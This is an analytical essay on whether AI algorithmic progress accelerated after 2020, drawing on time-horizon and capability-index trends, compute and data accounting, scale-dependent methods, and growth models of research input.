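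A more serious problem is that some doublings are easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI systems and finds that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of less than 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. The best models thus crossed the easier range in the same two years that their horizons seemed to start growing faster, so part of the apparent speed-up probably comes from the uneven difficulty of the tasks.

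This can't explain the growth after that point. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released almost a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between the two models, the horizon doubled roughly every three months. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be two to five months, which is still shorter than the seven months of the 2019 to 2025 trend.

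### The trend up to December 2026

Using data up to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score among reasoning models had risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The best score among other models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster pace had therefore lasted for two years without clearly increasing further.

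The line, extended beyond the data, reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90 per cent range from 165 to 175. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, almost exactly on the line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. That is about six points above the line and close to the top of the range. But Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, scores 126 in the September data but 122 in the version on Globaia's chart. Some of the jump may therefore come from the recalculation, and a single model is not enough to establish a second acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's internal version of the index have also been rising faster, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

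Time horizons have become harder to track because the best models can now do most of the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

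### Whether training compute explains the speed-up

The next step is to subtract what extra training compute would have added. Meta's Llama models can be used to estimate this roughly. Meta trained the models within each generation on about the same amount of text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times the parameters of the smallest and scores 15 ECI points higher. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times the parameters of the smallest and scores 14 points higher, or about 8 points for each tenfold increase. Ten times the compute therefore adds roughly 8 to 15 points.

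The table applies this to Epoch AI's compute estimates for three leading models.

| | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 15 months | 14 months |
| Gain in ECI | 4 points | 20 points |
| Growth in training compute | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| Gain that compute explains | 1 to 2 points | 3 to 6 points |
| Gain left over | 2 to 3 points | 14 to 17 points |

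Training compute explains only a small part of the difference. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is uncertain, but even the top of its range, about three times the central figure, leaves at least 7 of the 20 points unexplained. GPT-5 also scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

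The figures in the first column are suspiciously low, though. Two to three points correspond to only about a 1.4- to 2.3-fold reduction in compute over 15 months, less than almost any published estimate of algorithmic progress implies. OpenAI may have had unusually good methods in early 2023, which other companies needed a year to match. In that case, the table exaggerates the change in the underlying rate.

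### How much reasoning training adds

The remaining points include any gains from longer reasoning when people use the models. Gundlach and colleagues note that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required models that cost more to run.

Ho and Berg (2025), in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, tried to quantify the whole gain. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pre-training compute. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute a model without reasoning training would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On a set of PhD-level science questions, this ratio was about 9. Other pairs of models, and two mathematics benchmarks, gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about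 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute used.

To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus some reasoning training, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. This split may overstate training's share, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as its predecessor. However, the GPT models on the curve also improved in other ways as they grew, so the comparison overstates the benefit of extra compute and understates the gain from reasoning.

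Reaching the same mathematics score with a much smaller training run counts as algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts reinforcement learning on checkable tasks among the changes that can't really be expressed as "efficiency". This has some merit when the gains are very large, because the equivalent model without reasoning might need more text than exists, but the comparison is meaningful for a threefold or tenfold gain.

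However, a new method can produce a tenfold saving only once. Spread over 2024 and 2025, that saving adds a factor of about 3 a year, and from 2026 it adds nothing unless developers keep improving the method. The ECI shows a similar jump in September 2024, when the line for reasoning models begins about 5 points above the line for other models, equivalent to two to four times the compute. The jump can't explain why reasoning models then kept improving at 14 points a year instead of 6. Either the methods must have kept improving quickly or the compute behind them must have kept growing quickly.

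### Whether the speed-up is temporary

Capability gains may have sped up because companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, which had previously used very little compute. Suppose a company spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reinforcement learning. Raising the 1 to 10 increases the total by only 9 per cent. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and a third brings it to 1,100. The first two increases are cheap and quick, but the third is a major investment. If each tenfold increase adds a similar amount of capability, progress will be unusually fast until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget. Progress will then slow, limited by how fast companies can buy chips.

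Parts of this account fit the evidence well. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that reinforcement learning took about 10 per cent as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. For xAI's Grok 4, released three months later, its estimate is between 10 and 100 per cent. At least one company may therefore have used up most of the cheap increases in reinforcement learning compute by the middle of 2025.

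The expected slowdown has not appeared. GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5 about 13 months later, a slightly faster gain than the trend. But total training compute may have grown quickly over that period, which could have kept capability on trend while algorithms contributed less. Without reliable compute figures for the 2026 models, the steady trend can't rule this out.

Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that more reinforcement learning alone had such a large effect. Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring time horizons of about eight hours by August 2025. Companies did increase it greatly, but capabilities did not make very large jumps, and Greenblatt judged progress to be perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate.

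People who credit algorithms can also reply that the extra compute was valuable only because of a new method. In 2022 no developer knew how to turn a 10 per cent increase in training compute into a gain of this size. That is a good argument for counting the first gains from reasoning training as algorithmic, but a weaker one for counting the later gains that way. Once the method is known, if a company runs it for ten times as long, the added capability comes from compute, just as it does when the company trains a larger model.

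Algorithmic progress on the tasks these scales measure was probably faster in 2024 and 2025 than in the year or so after GPT-4. The evidence that it is still faster at the end of 2026 is much weaker, because it comes from capability trends, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much of those gains came from compute.

### Tasks that are hard to check

The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, a developer needs a way to score each attempt. This is easy for mathematics and code because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests, millions of times. Nobody can score a proposed research direction that way, since it may take months to find out whether it was any good.

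As expected, Ho and Berg found that reasoning models far outperformed other models on competition mathematics, but hardly at all on a creative writing benchmark or one for identifying where a photograph was taken. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks they looked at showed no improvement, so the gains are fairly broad. But people who build benchmarks prefer questions that are easy to mark, and reasoning training works best on these. The same bias affects the ECI and METR's original tasks. Gains also vary among subjects with checkable answers. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, three points behind a Claude model with a lower overall score.

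METR's November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

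These results measure how good the models are now, but models can be weak at something while improving at it quickly. To show that progress on such work has not sped up, people would have to grade models from before and after 2024 on the same tasks and to the same standard.

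## What the measured gains consist of

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, doubts that researchers find enough new methods each year to cut training compute by two-thirds, as a rate of 3 times a year seems to imply. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At his own best guess of 10 times a year, the newer model would be nearly a million times as efficient, yet the two designs look fairly similar. He offers two explanations. Some methods save more compute on larger training runs, so their measured value keeps growing for years after their invention, and much of the gain comes from better training data. In both cases the yearly factor can rise even if researchers invent training methods no faster than before.

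### Putting the old parts back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to itemise the roughly 22,000-fold saving in training compute that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' trend implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for its predecessor, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

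| Modern component | Predecessor | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a function applied to signals inside the network | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| Cosine schedule for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | Less than 1.05 times |
| All four together | All four predecessors | 1.33 times |

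Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 3.43-fold saving, but the four components together saved only 1.33-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. Each old component fits badly into a modern network, so swapping them in one at a time overstates how much each improvement saves. A company that tests its improvements this way and multiplies the results will overestimate its progress.

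Another reason published figures tend to be too high is that papers proposing a new method usually report a larger gain than later papers that compare several methods, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

They relied on published comparisons for methods that are hard to test on tiny models. For example, they credit mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, with a factor of about 2. Their own experiments accounted for a factor of less than 10, and the published comparisons for another factor of less than 10. Together these multiply to less than 100, far below 22,000.

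### Savings that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing efficiency gain when they varied the size of the training runs. They compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading design for language before the transformer arrived in 2017. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

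If the multiplier grows as a power of training compute, these two points are enough to find the exponent:

exponent = ln(26 / 6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42.

Ten times the compute then raises the multiplier about 2.6-fold. At 10²³ FLOP, roughly the scale of a large training run in the study's trend for 2024 and 2025, the multiplier would be

26 × (10²³ / (3 × 10¹⁶))^0.42 ≈ 14,000.

The multiplier grows with compute because transformers and LSTMs have different scaling laws. In a revised version of the paper, the part of the loss that training can remove scales as compute to the power −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. To match a transformer that receives ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times more. The transformer's advantage grows 2.4-fold with each such tenfold increase, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.39. This exponent is slightly below 0.42,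 but starting from the same multiplier of 26, it gives about 9,000 at 10²³ FLOP instead of 14,000.

No LSTM in the study was trained with as much as 10¹⁷ FLOP, so these calculations extrapolate to about a million times more compute than the data cover, which Ho calls heroic. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because few people have worked on scaling them. Researchers long believed that SGD, an older rule for adjusting parameters, was much worse for transformers than the now-standard Adam, until better settings closed most of the gap. Better settings might also improve the results of large LSTMs.

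Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total saving depends on the exponents. Their revised version puts the saving from 2012 to 2023 at 3,360 times, down from 6,930 in the original. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. As a yearly factor, however, the range is only 1.8 to 2.6. The study therefore gives little information about the exact size of the transformer's advantage, but it offers a believable account of how a few inventions could produce a yearly factor of 2 or more for a decade.

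The other large improvement that depends on scale is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into model size. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction saves almost no compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

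The original version of the paper puts the total saving from 2017 to 2025 at a factor of 21,400. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 846, and Chinchilla scaling for a factor of nearly 10. Everything else in the calculation comes to a factor of about 2.5 over eight years, or 12 per cent a year.

That remainder may be too small, because it counts mixture-of-experts as a fixed factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers that find larger savings that grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates 20 at 10²⁰. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, the leading companies now use at least one more method that saves more as their models grow. A University of Chicago team, whose work is summarised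 in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found through a literature review and small experiments that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

### What this does to a comparison with 2020

The measured rate of progress from scale-dependent methods depends on which older method they are compared with. Suppose a company trains a modern transformer with mixture-of-experts every year, changing only the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

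The measured rate also depends on how fast training runs grow. With an exponent of 0.42, a company that increases its compute fourfold a year increases its advantage over LSTMs 1.8-fold a year. If it increases compute tenfold a year instead, the advantage grows 2.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress appears to have accelerated without any new invention.

This effect seems to have weakened since 2020, judging by OpenAI's models. OpenAI used nearly 70 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, an increase of about 4.7 times a year. At that rate, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown about 1.9 times a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, compute grew only about 1.6 times a year, and the advantage would have grown 1.2 times a year. Scale dependence should therefore have slowed measured progress after GPT-4, so it is a poor explanation for the faster capability gains since 2024.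 Ho makes a similar point about the year before his February 2026 newsletter, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute. He thinks improvements in data are a better explanation for that period.

Scale dependence also affects some published estimates much more than others. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data run from 2012 to 2023 and include the switch to transformers, so their estimate of 3 times a year may include the transformer's growing advantage as if it were a stream of new improvements. In principle, a fit could avoid this by separating time from compute, because the data contain many transformers of different sizes and dates. But the later models were usually also larger, which makes the separation unreliable in practice. Scher's estimate of catch-up progress avoids this particular problem because every model in his data comes from 2023 or later and the comparison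 doesn't involve the LSTM.

Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the saving between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155 times instead of 21,400, or about 1.9 times a year instead of 3.5. Even that smaller saving comes almost entirely from the transformer. If growth in compute has inflated the older estimate of 3 times a year but not the recent estimates, the rate has risen more since 2020 than the published figures suggest.

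#### How companies probably measure it

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks the problem hardly affects the figures that AI companies calculate for themselves. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) is mainly about whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips, but its argument applies here too. Davidson guesses that companies compare their new methods with their own recent ones, every few months and at the scale they currently use. The LSTM dropped out of such comparisons long ago, so its growing disadvantage no longer adds to their figures.

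Some distortion remains, because compute grows between one model and the next. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The scaling curve for its 2025 methods implies that they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

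The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 is modest, and more frequent comparisons would shrink it, since compute grows less in a few months than in a year. This seems right if companies do measure progress this way. However, Davidson is guessing about their practice, and his argument supports only their internal figures, not an outside estimate that covers a decade.

Companies could settle the matter by publishing, for each new generation of models, the scaling curve of the previous methods and the performance of the new methods at the previous generation's compute. A company with such records back to 2020 could calculate each year's gain at constant compute and see whether it had risen. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and his colleague James Tillman argue for releasing this kind of data, which companies now keep internal. Karthik Tadepalli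 reaches a similar conclusion in GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model of AI research, uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress would feed on itself, more than all the other parameters combined.

### Better data

According to Ho, the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case that data rather than training methods drives most of the measured progress. Developers used to train on web pages with little selection. They now process the text heavily, add text written by other models, and tailor the whole collection to the tasks they want the model to do well. They also pay a great deal for this. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

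Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly by training models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which was filtered with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

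Patel and Han found that newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. If these savings were independent, together they would reduce compute by a factor of about 44. The newest recipe and data together reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, so the two gains overlap considerably. Patel and Han still consider them mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

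A rate of 1.57 is also far below most other estimates. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, including the small scale and the choice of test. Training on the Pile, which contains scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, gave worse results on their benchmarks than training on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with general questions in English. The ranking might well be different on a coding test.

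Data gains may also shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A large model can absorb much more, and strict filtering may leave so little text that developers have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than using more text of lower average quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper that Forethought cites, claims that with enough compute, not filtering at all works best. Small experiments may instead understate the gains from new training methods, since many of these methods exist to keep very large runs stable or affordable. The 12 to 3.7 split is good evidence about small models, but the balance could be quite different for the largest ones.

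Scale dependence is more likely than better data to explain the older rate estimated by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Their estimate rests mainly on predicting Wikipedia text, so data aimed at particular tasks would barely have affected it. Their fit did attribute nearly all the progress to models needing less training text, which is what better data would produce, but Ho gives this result little weight because small changes to the fit sometimes reversed it. Better data can explain more of the high recent estimates, which rest on benchmarks.

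#### Filtering, synthetic data and distillation

Gains from data are often hard to separate from gains from algorithms. Filtering improves the data, but the filter is itself an algorithm. Synthetic data, which models generate for training, is even harder to classify. One commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its training data was entirely new, but that data existed only because of a better algorithm. The commenter also notes that the problem sets companies now use for reinforcement learning would have been useless before anyone knew how to train on them.

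Distillation raises a different problem, because compute estimates usually leave out the teacher model. Suppose a company trains a large model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains a small one on its outputs with 10²³ FLOP. If the small model matches an older model that took 10²⁴ FLOP, it appears to have needed a tenth of the compute. Including the teacher, the company used about ten times as much compute as the older model took. Leaving the teacher out makes sense if the company would have trained it anyway or uses it to train many small models, but the company couldn't have reached the same ability with only 10²³ FLOP.

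Distillation can keep raising efficiency after developers first adopt it, because student models improve whenever their teachers do. A developer who distills this year's best model can match last year's student with a smaller network. The teachers improve partly because of larger training runs, so growth in one company's compute can appear as algorithmic progress in another company's small models.

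It is unclear how much this affects the published estimates. Ho points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found extremely fast progress, and he is not convinced that data and scale dependence together fully explain the numbers.

### How much is left for new training methods

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that people use one term for several quite different kinds of gain.

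| Kind of gain | Examples | Byrnes's view of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Core training method | Network design, rules for adjusting parameters | Large for the transformer, then probably less than 10 times from 2018 to early 2026 |
| Longer inputs | Designs that need less memory for long texts | Very important, but he gives no number |
| Fuller use of chips | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3 to 20 times on one fixed setup, with a ceiling |
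| Better data | Expert-written examples, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but uncertain for training |
| New abilities | Reasoning, image input, use of tools | Cannot be expressed as efficiency |

Ten times over eight years is about 1.3 times a year, far below Amodei's 4 times a year. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, its new cluster may run at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed instead of 60, because the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Engineers then work to get it back to 60. Amodei might count that as a multiplier of 1.5, but the company's compute figure already includes the useful work expected of the extra chips.

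Figures collected by one commenter support this. Large training runs used 30 per cent of their chips' theoretical speed in 2019, 46 per cent in 2022 and between 38 and 55 per cent in 2024 and 2025. That is less than a twofold improvement in six years, despite a great deal of engineering work.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, a reduction by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from fuller use of chips, 5 from training methods and 8 from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by a combined factor of 40, or about 1.7 per year. He guessed these factors to see whether his account could fit the total, so they show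 only that a large fall in cost is compatible with fairly slow progress in training methods.

In one of several good objections, a reader listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including Muon, a newer rule for adjusting parameters that the reader credits with a factor of about 2. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to the first half of 2023, so these methods were outside its scope. That cutoff limits the study's use as evidence about a recent speed-up, since the period in question begins roughly where its data end. Byrnes has since raised his own estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times.

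Another objection was that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain, as it does in Ho and Berg's estimate. Byrnes replied that he never meant to play down the gains from reasoning training, and that neither the 8-month halving time nor Amodei's 4-month one seemed to include them. This is a fair defence of how he read those two figures. But leaving out reasoning training when judging whether progress has sped up means ignoring the change that probably did most to improve models after 2024.

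A dispute about an older model shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell what caused a gain. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the score of two model families from 2023 on a test of common-sense text completion while using roughly a tenth of their compute. The commenter who raised this thought it showed a large advantage in methods, since none of the models used distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on a collection with about twenty times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and the older model was more efficient in both cases.

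Another reader pointed out that Amodei had given 4 times a year only as the current rate. Byrnes conceded the point but said he would be surprised if progress were much faster now than in 2020, because there were presumably more easy gains to find then. A commenter replied that Amodei might cite the growing number of researchers and perhaps some help from AI.

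## The argument from more researchers and more experiments

The growing number of researchers is the simplest reason to expect that algorithmic progress has sped up. The argument runs as follows.

1. Far more people work on language models than in 2020, and they can run far more experiments.
2. More research input, meaning labour and experiment compute, yields more improvements.
3. Therefore improvements come faster than in 2020.

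The premises are largely true, but they don't show that progress is faster now than in 2020. If improvements get harder to find, a company needs a growing research effort just to keep efficiency rising by the same factor each year. Progress then speeds up permanently only if that effort grows faster than before.

### Staff and experiments since 2020

OpenAI had about 120 employees in 2020, and the paper that introduced GPT-3 has 31 authors. Anthropic did not exist yet. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each had thousands of full-time staff, although Google DeepMind still had far more, according to Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub*.

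The most precise recent figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of its public share sale. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its staff therefore grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Press reports suggest that OpenAI's staff was growing only about 1.7-fold a year in 2025, though market-research firms put its headcount about twice as high as the press did.

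Google's headcount is harder to compare over time. In 2020 many of its language researchers worked at Google Brain, which was separate from DeepMind until Google merged the two in 2023. Epoch AI counts the merged division from then on, so its series jumps that year even though Google may have hired very few people.

All these totals include people who don't work on training methods. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and a company growing that fast needs salespeople, lawyers and engineers to keep the service running. If a company grows from 1,000 employees, 300 of them researchers, to 5,000 employees, 900 of them researchers, its staff has grown fivefold but its research staff only threefold. Even "researcher" is too broad a category, since many researchers test models for dangerous behaviour or build products. Algorithmic progress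 depends on the people who improve training methods and data, and there is no good public count of them. Their number has certainly grown a great deal since 2020, but probably by a smaller factor than total staff.

Spending on compute has grown faster than staff numbers. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

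Some of that money pays for serving customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026, and that most of the bill went to research and development. If nearly all of the rest was R&D, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in six months. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D compute spending for all of 2025 at $4.1 billion, so the annual rate has roughly tripled.

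Only a small part of R&D compute goes to the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and only about $500 million of that on final runs. The other 90 per cent went to experiments, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took about 23 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The share of experiments would be lower if measured in operations instead of dollars, because chips spend more time idle between short jobs that often fail than during one long run.

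The $5 billion is Epoch AI's rough estimate, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, the latter spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Assuming three years would make the total $6 billion. For 2025, Epoch AI gives a projection of about $9 billion, and infers that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final training run was smaller.

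### Why a larger workforce does not keep the rate up

Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation of this kind:

g = δ × E^λ × A^(−β).

Here A is the efficiency of the best methods, g is the rate at which A grows, E is the research input at a given time, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress goes when more people work and more experiments run at the same time. Doubling the input doubles the rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 1.4 if λ is 0.5, because some of the extra work is redundant. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same input produces half the former rate once efficiency has doubled.

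For progress to continue at a constant rate, growth in input has to offset the growing difficulty exactly. E^λ must therefore grow as fast as A^β. In terms of logarithmic growth rates,

λ × (growth rate of E) = β × g,

which gives

g = r × (growth rate of E), where r = λ/β.

Ho, in his newsletter for Epoch AI, defines r, the returns to research, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. He notes that published estimates of r for AI software are very uncertain but fall on both sides of 1. If research input grows by some factor each year, efficiency grows by that factor raised to the power r. For example, if input doubles every year and r is 1.5, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year.

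In the long-run result, the rate of progress depends on how fast the workforce grows, not on its size. A field of 100 researchers progresses at the same rate as a field of 10,000 if both grow by half every year. The larger field has much better methods, but it needs more researchers to progress at that rate because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

In a simple case, a sudden increase in research input speeds up progress at first, but the gain then fades. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that the rate of progress is proportional to research input divided by efficiency (E/A), and that a company's input and efficiency have been doubling at the same steady pace. The company then doubles its input overnight and afterwards lets it grow as before. Progress is immediately twice as fast. After one of the old doubling times, input is 4 times its original level and efficiency is 3 times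 its original level, so the rate of progress is 4/3, or 1.33, times the old one. After two doubling times, input is at 8 and efficiency at 7, and the rate is 1.14 times the old one.

The table compares this company with one that hires nobody overnight but makes its input grow twice as fast from then on.

| Former doubling times since the change | Rate after a one-off doubling of input | Rate after input starts growing twice as fast |
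|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 times the old rate | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.97 |

If efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months. The one-off doubling would immediately raise the yearly factor from 3 to 9, but the factor would fall back to 3.5 after about 15 months. A burst of hiring in 2021 would therefore have almost no effect on the rate of progress in 2026, though it would still leave the company's methods nearly twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If a company stopped increasing its research input, its rate of progress would fall to 59 per cent of the old rate after 7.6 months, the former doubling time.

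The boost lasts longer if the difficulty of finding improvements rises more slowly. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, so that r is 2, the boost takes twice as many doublings of efficiency to fade by a given amount as it does when β is 1. The boost eventually fades for any β above zero.

### Whether research input is growing faster than before 2020

For the model to explain a rise in the published yearly factor from 3 to 10 with r unchanged, the logarithmic growth rate of research input must have roughly doubled. If input used to double every year, it would now have to more than quadruple every year. Amodei's figures of 1.68 and 4 would require the logarithmic growth rate to be 2.7 times what it was.

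Figures from before 2020 are sparse, and none of them measures research input on language models directly. Three rough substitutes give the following picture.

| Measure | Earlier growth a year | Later growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | 1.4 times (2015–2020) | 1.2 times (2020–2025) |
| Compute of the largest training runs | About 8 times (2012–2018) | 4.7 times (GPT-3 to GPT-4), then 1.6 (GPT-4 to GPT-5) |
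| OpenAI's spending on compute | 2.6 times (2017–2024) | About 3 times (recent years) |

NeurIPS received about 1,800 papers in 2015, 9,500 in 2020 and 21,600 in 2025. The field is much larger than it was in 2020, but by this count it has grown more slowly since then than in the previous five years. One conference is a poor measure of the whole field, because researchers can submit their work elsewhere and the leading companies now publish less of what they find. But the slowdown is large enough that a claim of faster growth would need good evidence from another source.

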